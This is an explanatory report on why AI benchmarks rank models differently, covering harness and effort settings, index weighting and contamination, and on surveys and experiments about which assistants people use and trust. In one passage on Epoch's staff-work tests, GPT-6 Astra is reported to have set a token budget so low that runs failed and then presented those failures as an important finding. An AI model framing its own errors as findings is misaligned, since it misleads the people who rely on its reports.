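# How users choose between AI models when benchmarks disagree

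## Why do tests of AI models disagree about which one is best?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, write, code and carry out long computer tasks. At the end of 2026, the leading models come from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) and Google (the Gemini 4 family). Companies, researchers and journalists test these models constantly, and their tests rank the models differently. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led a well-known index, while Astra led a new benchmark of professional work. Astra scored either 100% or 70% on a set of puzzle games, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

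Because the tests don't settle which model is best, anyone who has to pick one also relies on voting sites, reviews, the brand, what colleagues use, and how the model talks. Most of the reasons the tests don't settle it are easy to understand.

### What people choose, and who is choosing

The tests discussed here measure models, but most people use an assistant. A model is the trained system that produces answers. An assistant is the product around it, including the app, its memory of earlier conversations, its web search, its price and its limits. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are assistants, although Google and Anthropic also use the names Gemini and Claude for their models. One model can be used in several products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company sells its newest pair of models through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other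 companies' programs call a model.

Which model is a good choice depends on who is paying. Someone using an app pays nothing or a flat monthly fee, so heavy use runs into usage limits, whereas a business would get a larger bill. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French comparison site Le Recul, concluded that a $20-a-month plan did not allow normal use of either model, both then their makers' newest, so a subscriber on that plan could hardly use whichever one was better.

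A developer who builds software on a model pays by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. When two models tie on quality, one can still be the clear choice for developers because it is cheaper or faster. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, and Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The full set of runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5, and the median run took 5.4 minutes and 9.7 minutes respectively. A company buying a model for its staff has to consider the same costs, as well as security and contracts, and the staff may prefer a different model from the one it chooses.

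Researchers study these choices through stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. The two can differ. For example, someone may tell a survey that accuracy matters most but keep using whichever app came with their phone. Some people also multi-home, which means they use two or more competing models or assistants over the same period, such as ChatGPT for letters and Claude for code. They need to know which model suits each job more than which one is best overall.

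### One score from many tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A composite index averages several benchmarks into a single score, using weights its makers choose. Some rankings instead use human preference votes. On the public site Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users pick the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking.

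Current AI models are uneven, so which one scores best can depend heavily on which tasks a test includes and how much weight it gives each one. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls their abilities "jagged". He judged Fable 5.2 to be at an expert's level in some work and well behind people in other work.

Two indexes can rank the same models differently because they weight skills differently, even if neither contains an error. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 60 on factual questions, while model B scores 75 and 78. With equal weights, B leads by 76.5 to 75. If coding counts twice as much as factual questions, A leads by 80 to 76. If coding gets a share *w* of the total weight, A scores 60 + 30*w* and B scores 78 − 3*w*, so they tie when *w* is 6/11, or about 55%. An index that gives coding half the weight therefore ranks B first, while one that gives it 60% ranks A first.

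Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, led the Epoch Capabilities Index in the autumn. It scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164 on the index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on the software engineering benchmarks Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A programmer who relied on the overall score would have picked the model that did worse on software engineering.

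Index makers also release new versions, and people keep citing results from old ones. The comparison from Le Recul traced a widely repeated 66 to 61 win for Anthropic to an outdated version of an independent index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on the version that was current at the time.

Benchmarks differ in which tasks they include as well as how they weight them, because reasonable people disagree about what a model is for. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, argues that a test of frontier models should cover the fields where such models are worth most. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance, law, biology and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Kan and colleagues criticise rival benchmarks for picking fields by their share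 of the economy, since many ordinary tasks cannot justify the price of a top model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, though they rated it poor at software engineering. The result may be useful to a law firm, but a software company would have to look beyond the overall ranking, and a housing office would learn little from it.

### Same model, different test

The test setup causes the largest swings in results. To play a game or repair a program, a model needs software, called a harness, that shows it the current state, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. The clearest example of how much the harness matters is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score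 depends on how many moves it needs compared with a person new to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The newest figures, which ARC Prize released on December 4, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

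| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The newer figure of 81.2% widens its lead over Astra from about nine points to eleven. Comparing Fable's 81.2% with Astra's 100% reverses the order, but those scores come from different harnesses, so the gap reflects the harnesses as much as the models. The same mistake puts Gemini 4 Argon 16 points ahead of Fable 5.2, although it trails by 31 points when both are tested on the same harness.

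The same model can score differently under a benchmark's standard setup and one adapted to the model. Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's September result to the setup in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest, had argued for the adapted setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the company turned on retained reasoning and compression, both of which are settings in its API. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies, but a developer who buys Astra can turn on those settings too, so the adapted score is closer to the performance that developer is paying for.

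Outsiders can change a model's score as much as its maker can. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model. A little of that gain may come from reruns, since the team used a higher effort setting to retry games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

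Tests can also disagree because they use different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it acts. On the standard harness, ARC Prize recorded 38.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, which beats Astra at medium effort but not at the two higher settings. The maximum was also the cheapest of the three, at about $26,000 for the whole test against $48,000 for medium, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. That saving does not carry over to other work, where Le Recul judged the maximum setting the worst purchase in both companies' catalogues.

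### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops separating models when the best ones get nearly everything right, which testers call saturation. The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When scores are that high, a gap of a point or two between models may come down to a few ambiguous questions. Harder tests can still show large differences that a saturated benchmark would hide. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, about twice the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 met it on 6.3%.

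Benchmark tasks and answers that are on the open web may also end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall answers it should have worked out. This is one reason ARC Prize keeps some games private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the private games in July, compared with 13.33% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues report both figures but do not show that the two sets are equally hard.

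Epoch AI used a video game to check whether models were relying on prior knowledge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old and players have written about it at length, so a model may know a good deal about it before playing. Epoch's researchers therefore also had models play the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two percentages do not measure the effect of prior knowledge, but they make it unlikely that the model relied on memory alone.

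Some benchmarks are badly made. In the same month, Epoch published reviews of several. It graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and it could not find enough information to grade four more.

### Level on the index, far apart at work

Epoch AI has also compared the leading models on its own staff's work, where the disagreement between tests looks most like a problem a buyer would have. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Its score was the share of the requirements for human staff that its work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%.

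In November Epoch published results for their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

The October work offers some reasons why an index could miss such a gap. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out, and companies sometimes train models towards the tests. Brand and Burnham (2026) had already objected in February, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that even benchmarks of office work consist of tidy, self-contained tasks. Real work goes wrong in messier ways. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could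 not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style. A human reviewer spots either fault at once, but a benchmark that only checks for one correct number per question would not record them.

Still, a 17-point gap on a test this small is not very reliable. If the 11 tasks count equally, one task that goes from complete failure to complete success moves the average by nine points, and in October each model attempted each task only once. The tasks also come from a single employer that does research, so the gap is a good reason for a research group to try Fable 5.2 first but a weak reason for a call centre to do so.

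### What a user would need to know

Someone who pays for one assistant might see TecStudio's headline *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which reports that Astra scored 100% and that users complain of faults. To weigh that against a rival's score, the reader would need to know whether ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games are relevant to their work, which harness produced the 100%, and what the rival scored with the same harness, but the headline includes none of this.

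Readers also need to know how much time and money a model used to earn its score. O’Shei (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. TecStudio puts Astra's cost on the same index at $4 per task. Someone who wants a reply within a minute won't get the performance that earned Fable 5.2 its score, but may not need it. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

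A user's subscription may also limit access to the tested model or exclude it, and the assistant's default effort setting may be well below the one used in the test. The most reliable way to avoid these problems is to do as Epoch did and give both models a dozen pieces of one's own work, then mark the results. That takes time and access to both models. It also takes enough knowledge of the subject to notice when a confident answer is wrong, and many people use an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

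## Which assistants do people use, and what reasons do they give?

Roughly nine in ten American adults who use AI chatbots use ChatGPT. The most dependable figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from a panel that represents the whole adult population. It found that 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% xAI's Grok, 6% Anthropic's Claude and 3% the companion service Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use chatbots, so the average user uses between two and three of them.

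ChatGPT leads at every age, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Among adults under 30, 61% use ChatGPT and 10% use Claude, compared with 19% and 1% of those aged 65 or over. ChatGPT's overall share was 34% a year earlier, but Pew has since changed the wording of its question, which may account for some of the rise.

People may use one assistant but prefer another. YouGov (2026), a polling company that sells brand data, asks Americans who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider, and then which of those they like or prefer using most. From February to July, 33.7% picked ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini, 8.2% Copilot, 7.7% Apple's voice assistant Siri and 6.1% Claude. Over those months, Gemini gained 6.8 points and ChatGPT lost 5.9. ChatGPT's lead also varies by generation. Among Generation X,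 it leads Gemini by only 24.9% to 22.8%, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z turns to AI for decisions and ideas*.

YouGov (2026) ran the same tracking in Britain, where ChatGPT came first with 30.0% and Amazon's Alexa second with 12.7%, ahead of Copilot (11.6%), Gemini (11.3%) and Claude (4.3%). Alexa's position suggests that many respondents were thinking of a smart speaker and had never compared the leading models. YouGov also reports that ChatGPT fell from 35.8% to 30.7% between March and July. However, its smallest March sample had only a little over 100 people, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the fall could easily be chance.

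Worldwide estimates disagree much more. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites end-of-May estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that give ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Another firm, Graphite, put ChatGPT above 81% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The firms counted different things. Sensor Tower's shares match its counts of monthly users, so someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as much as someone who opens it every day. Graphite counted sessions across six chatbots, which gives heavy users more weight. If both estimates are roughly right, ChatGPT's users open it far more often than users of the other chatbots open theirs.

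### Different samples, different winners

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is the most detailed survey of how people choose between assistants. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. She works for Profound, a company that sells services to help brands appear in assistants' answers. Profound has no obvious reason to favour one assistant, but it benefits when companies see assistants as a market they need to watch.

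Zou defines a person's main assistant as the one that handles most of their tasks. The last column of the table shows Pew's figures divided by 49%, the share of adults who use chatbots, to make the two surveys more comparable.

| Assistant | Aware of it (Zou) | Used it in past month (Zou) | Main assistant (Zou) | Use it, as share of chatbot users (from Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 90% |
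| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 49% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 35% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 16% |

The two surveys agree closely on ChatGPT and Copilot. For Claude, Zou's figure is nearly three times Pew's, and some of that difference could be growth between February and June. But Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos also found low numbers in March and April, when 3.0% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. That is less than a tenth of chatbot users, though Zou's figure covers a month. The most likely explanation is that people who take paid online surveys also try more software. Zou weights her sample by age and education, which would not correct for that. Her figures for main assistants look more reliable, since her 7.0% for Claude is close to YouGov's 6.1%.

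Reader polls are much less accurate. In Android Authority's *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever*, Gemini took 71.5% of more than 2,000 votes, Claude 13.5% and ChatGPT 12.8%. The site's readers follow Android phones, many of which come with Gemini. A second poll, in the site's *Reader survey says Gemini is far more popular*, drew over 8,000 votes, with just under 40% for Gemini, 25.4% for Claude and 20.9% for ChatGPT. That poll also let readers say they used all three, and 13.9% did. Even if all those votes had gone to Gemini, its share would have been about 54%, at least 17 points lower than in the other poll.

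*Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)* (Harvey, 2026) reports that 46% of 3,143 votes from readers of the AI newsletter The Neuron went to Claude, 25% to ChatGPT and 14% to Gemini. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error under two points. Pew's figures imply that only about one chatbot user in eight uses Claude at all, so the poll differs from the public by far more than that. More votes would not have helped, because they would have come from the same sort of reader. Harvey acknowledges that readers chose whether to vote, and the poll is still a fair guide to what keen followers of AI news were using in April 2026.

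### One main assistant and a few others

Most people have tried several assistants but use one for most of their work. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of task. That 43% covers people who named at least two different main assistants across six categories of task, such as coding, looking things up and personal advice. It excludes someone who asks ChatGPT everything and occasionally checks the answer with Gemini.

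Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that people in a very different group had tried multiple assistants at a similar rate. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, largely through Reddit and professional networks. Nearly 80% of those who described their habits used AI every day, and software developers were the largest occupation. Among 170 active users, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the past six months and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that people treat assistants as interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible. Zou's 43% is a reason to doubt that, since people can have a second app on their phone without moving their work to it.

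In Zou's survey, about 68% of people who had used ChatGPT in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with 33% for Gemini and 21% for Claude.

Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users overall, but for 33% of people who used AI to code, close behind ChatGPT's 39% and well ahead of Gemini's 15%. Copilot's share was roughly twice as high for work tasks as for personal ones. An overall popularity ranking hides these differences between tasks, much as an overall benchmark score does. People who mainly use Claude are younger on average (33, against 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini), but Zou points out that young people still choose ChatGPT far more often than Claude.

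### The reasons people give

Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant, from 1 to 5. The scores for individual assistants come from a second wave of 237 people, so some scores are based on small groups.

ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest, at 4.06, followed by speed (3.86) and fit with their work (3.83). They rated answer quality only 3.55. Claude's 45 raters rated fit with their work (3.84) and answer quality (3.80) highest, and its interface 3.47. DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant, spread by word of mouth, which its users rated 4.02. They rated its interface and speed 3.00 each. Grok's users rated its looser content policy highest, at 3.69.

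The half-point gap between the ratings for interface and answer quality among 139 ChatGPT users is probably real. A few more respondents could change how Claude users' reasons rank, and could also change the quarter-point gap by which they rate answer quality higher than ChatGPT users do. Awan and colleagues call the pattern among DeepSeek users the most distinctive. These users rate word of mouth a full point above interface and speed, and the researchers think they put up with the interface mainly for the quality of the answers.

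Zou found a similar contrast between fit and habit. Of all the groups, people who mainly used Claude gave the highest ratings for how well their assistant matched their needs (4.0 out of 5) and the lowest for habit as a reason for staying (3.3). People who mainly used Gemini rated switching as the least burdensome (2.9), yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants (38%, compared with 51% of Claude's main users).

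Some people hardly choose their assistant because it comes with their job or their phone. Several of the Copilot users who wrote to The Neuron said their employer made them use it and they would rather have Claude. That fits Zou's payment figures, in which only 28% of Copilot's paying users had bought the plan themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. Two Android Authority readers had Gemini because it came with a Pixel phone; one used it and the other was getting rid of it.

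The Neuron's readers also gave reasons that Awan and colleagues did not list as options. Claude's supporters praised its coding and long-form writing, but a fair number cited ethics or dislike of the people who run rival companies. ChatGPT's supporters mentioned price, habit and the information it already had about their projects. All of these are stated preferences, and people don't always know why they do things. Someone who stays with ChatGPT out of habit may sincerely credit the interface, which is one reason to run experiments on brand and habit as well.

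### What people would pay for

Zou also ran a choice experiment, which gets a little closer to behaviour than asking for ratings. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, or could take neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans review conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model in which each plan has a value *V* that adds up the effects of its features and its price:

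*V* = *a* × review + *b* × training + *c* × sponsored + *p* × price

The chance that someone picks plan 1 over plan 2 is exp(*V*₁) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂)), so equal values mean an even split. Dividing a feature's effect on *V* by the size of the effect of a one-dollar price increase gives the feature's value in dollars. On average, respondents valued freedom from human review at $11.20 a month, so a plan without human review could cost that much more than an otherwise identical plan and attract as many people. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. For very sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. Respondents named price as their main reason more often than any other reason, for 38% of their choices.

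These amounts are probably too high as forecasts of spending. The $11.20 figure is more than half the price of a $20 plan, yet only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, and about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them. Zou also excluded the choices where people took neither plan, so the figures describe people who would buy one. She treats the amounts as relative values, and the order of the three is more believable than the dollar figures.

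The experiment did not include accuracy as a feature. It can't show how much people would pay per month for an assistant that made half as many mistakes, or for one that was more open about its uncertainty.

### What people complain about

Awan and colleagues asked respondents in both waves to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models and sorted 170 answers into themes. The most common was hallucination, such as invented facts and citations (22.4%), followed by censorship (15.3%), losing track of the conversation (10.0%), usage limits (8.8%) and slow responses (8.2%). Only five people (2.9%) complained of sycophancy, meaning the assistant agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

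The low figure for sycophancy may understate how common it is, because people named what frustrated them most, and someone who enjoys being agreed with, or doesn't notice it, would not report it. Invented citations are easier to catch, at least for people who look them up. Awan and colleagues also sorted the responses themselves without checking whether independent readers would agree, and they advise treating the counts as rough.

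Accuracy ranked lower when respondents to the same survey said what they wanted from their preferred assistant. Image and video generation came first with 15.7% of 159 answers, followed by long-term memory with 11.9%, while 8.8% asked for better factual accuracy.

Awan and colleagues describe hallucination and censorship as a direct trade-off, in which tighter filters reduce made-up content but produce more refusals, and looser filters do the opposite. They don't test this. To support it, they would need to show at least that assistants with fewer complaints of one kind get more of the other. In the answers they collected, ChatGPT was prominent in both kinds of complaint, although it also had the most users.

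The claim also conflates refusing a request because of a content rule, as when a model won't write a violent scene, with abstaining, as when it says it doesn't know a date. The complaints that Awan and colleagues counted as censorship were about content rules, and included excessive refusals and blocked creative work. A company could drop its rule about violent scenes without causing its model to invent more citations.

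Hallucination trades off against abstention, at least while a model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its developer then trains it to say "I don't know" when unsure, and it abstains on 25 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong. Wrong answers fall from 30 to 10, and right answers from 70 to 65. The better the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, the fewer right answers it loses. A model that knows more, or looks facts up, can make fewer mistakes without abstaining more often. The trade-off is therefore looser than Awan and colleagues suggest, and it has little to do with content filters.

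### A three-way tie on satisfaction

In the survey by Awan and colleagues, users were almost equally satisfied with the top three assistants, rating Claude 3.80 out of 5 and both ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78. Gemini scored 3.51. The researchers take this as a sign that users now find the leading assistants about equally good, though they acknowledge that a five-point scale may have compressed the differences.

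The satisfaction ratings probably hid some preferences between assistants. If a hundred people use two assistants, all prefer the first, and all tick "somewhat satisfied" for both, the scores still tie. The sample is also too small to establish a tie between Claude and ChatGPT. Given the spread of the answers and the 45 people who rated Claude, the true gap between the two could be about a third of a point in either direction, which is more than the 0.27 points between ChatGPT and Gemini.

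Different people also rated each assistant, and their ratings varied greatly with which assistant they had used first. The 100 ChatGPT users who had started with it gave it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who came to it after another assistant gave it 2.82. This difference of 1.34 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst assistants in the survey. About 72% of ChatGPT's raters had started with it, while only 29% of Claude's had started with Claude. If ChatGPT had had the same mix of raters as Claude, its average would have been about 3.2, and there would have been no tie. This calculation shows that the mix of raters could easily create or hide a tie, but it doesn't show which assistant is better, because Awan and colleagues do not split Claude's scores in the same way.

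Awan and colleagues suggest that people who start with ChatGPT get used to it and judge it by the standard it set. People who came to it from another assistant may also have already been hard to please, or may have kept ChatGPT as a second choice for jobs their favourite does badly. The comparison was exploratory, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Larger surveys rank the assistants differently. In *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which sells satisfaction data to companies, surveyed 2,711 adults, 44% of whom had recently used AI. YouGov calculates satisfaction scores by subtracting the share of dissatisfied users from the share of satisfied ones, counting both current and former users. The trade journalist Sellers reports the American scores in *The AI model insurers keep signing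 deals with* (2026) and the British scores in *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (2026).

| Assistant | Awan and colleagues (1 to 5) | ACSI (0 to 100) | YouGov, US (net) | YouGov, UK (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | 73 | 59.3 | 56.2 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 73 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | 76 | 51.3 | 46.5 |

Gemini is last in two columns and first in another, so differences of a few points mean little. Claude's lead in both of YouGov's countries is the most consistent result, and much of it comes from former users. Among current American users, Claude scores 76.0 and ChatGPT 72.5, but among former users Claude scores 30.4 and ChatGPT −2.8. Since almost everyone who tries AI tries ChatGPT, its former users may include many who disliked chatbots in general. A survey of only current users would leave out former users and make nearly every assistant look good.

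The surveys also seem to disagree about paid plans. ACSI found much higher satisfaction among subscribers, who gave ChatGPT a score of 80 and Gemini 82. Awan and colleagues found no significant difference and conclude that paying does not meaningfully increase satisfaction. But they compared only 69 paying ChatGPT users with 69 free users, so they could have missed a difference as large as ACSI's. Even if subscribers are more satisfied, paying may not be the cause, because people who already like an assistant are more likely to subscribe.

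### Trust before and after use

AI users give better-known assistants more credit for accuracy. YouGov scores each tool by taking the percentage of AI users who say it gives accurate information and subtracting the percentage who say it gives inaccurate information. In the United States, ChatGPT scores 30.3, Gemini 25.3 and Claude 14.4. But only 59.3% of those users have heard of Claude, and among them it scores 24.3. ChatGPT scores about 32 among the 94.3% who have heard of it. Most of Claude's deficit therefore comes from people who have no opinion of it. Separate YouGov figures put Claude 7.5 points above ChatGPT on satisfaction and 7.4 points below it on recommendations.

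Zou asked people to rank the companies' assistants by trust. Claude beat ChatGPT by 59% to 41% among 592 people and Gemini by 66% to 34% among 535, while ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40% among 1,081. The paper's abstract describes these as the views of "users of both platforms", but the table of results covers respondents who ranked both. The usage figures imply that at least about 1,260 respondents had used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month, but only 1,081 ranked both, so some people who had used both left one out of their ranking. If they left out the one they trusted less, the comparisons exclude the people with the strongest views, and Claude's results come only from people who trusted it enough to rank it.

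A second measure avoids that problem. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it in their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. This 35-point gap was the widest for any assistant. ChatGPT was in the top three for 54% of its non-users and, given its 24-point gap, about 78% of its users. So the two assistants' own users trust them about equally, but non-users trust ChatGPT more. Gemini did best among non-users, at 60%.

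Zou's survey can't show whether using an assistant leads people to trust it or the reverse, as she says in her conclusion. Her abstract attributes trust to use rather than reputation, but it is just as possible that people who already trust Anthropic are the ones who try Claude. Figures from other countries have the same limitation. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose over the year in nearly every country it tracks, with distrust concentrated in the rich English-speaking ones. In Japan, each assistant's share of users rose by 15.5 points, and trust in both rose too. To test whether use causes trust, a researcher would have to give people an assistant they had not chosen and measure their trust before and after.

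## How much do brand, habit and recommendations decide?

As with trust, surveys can't easily show whether brands, defaults, habits and recommendations affect which assistant people choose, because people who like an assistant also tend to know its name, keep it on their phone and praise it to friends. Researchers have come closest to separating cause from effect for brands, since they can change the name on a model without changing the model. Most of the evidence on the other influences comes from usage records and interviews.

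### The same model under another name

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 American adults work with a model after reading a description of it that was often false. The description gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to other models from the same company. Half the participants used one of three OpenAI models and read about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The other half used one of three Anthropic models and read about Claude 3, 3.5 or 4. The researchers randomly assigned the combinations, with 54 people reading about a stronger model than the one they used, 54 about a weaker one and 54 about the right one.

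Participants gave these average ratings after reading the page or pages of their group, before they had used the model:

| The page described | Useful and easy to use (1 to 5) | Intelligent (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| the actual model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| a weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is a quarter of a point (0.43 standard deviations) for usefulness and two-thirds of a point (0.66 standard deviations) for intelligence. Because participants were randomly assigned a page to read, this is good evidence that the page caused the gap. Morabito and colleagues found no sign that regular chatbot users were harder to sway.

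Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The ratings of the two misled groups moved closer together, but people who had expected a stronger model still gave higher ratings, even though two-thirds of them had used the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of those who had expected a weaker model had used the strongest. The significance tests cover the gap before the tasks, so the size of the gap afterwards is less certain. It also comes from a single session and may shrink over weeks of use.

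The description of the model changed how people worked but had no clear effect on the quality of their work. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording. Each step up in the actual model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations, while a more flattering description raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance.

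The quality of people's work barely predicted how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations predicted it fairly well. This part of the evidence is weaker, partly because the quality grades may have been too noisy to show a real link between quality and opinion. GPT-5 assigned the grades, which correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Someone in a good mood might also say both that the model met their expectations and that it was intelligent, without one opinion causing the other.

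The scores for reasoning and creativity came from Arena's rankings, so a published ranking may influence what people later think of a model they use themselves. But each participant saw models from only one company, so the experiment measures how much sounding new and strong helps a model. It can't show whether people would rate the same answer higher under OpenAI's name than under Anthropic's.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names on texts, but used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as the judges. Without labels, Gemini preferred its own text 45.3% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split between the three. That fell to 11.3% when the text carried Gemini's name and rose to 51.4% when it carried Claude's. These effects are large enough to justify hiding names from AI judges, but people may react less strongly or favour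 other names.

A name can also suggest a model's country of origin. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced 403 American adults to a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which argued against their views on government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, the Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions but not in its competence. After three rounds of debate, both groups had changed their minds by similar amounts.

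That experiment gives causal evidence about trust and persuasion, but participants could not pick their chatbot. If they could have, the Chinese label might have stopped some of them from opening it. Both brands were also invented, so neither had years of advertising or bad press behind it.

### Assistants that come with the phone or the job

Defaults matter most to people who never compare assistants. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, and some employers provide one assistant and discourage others.

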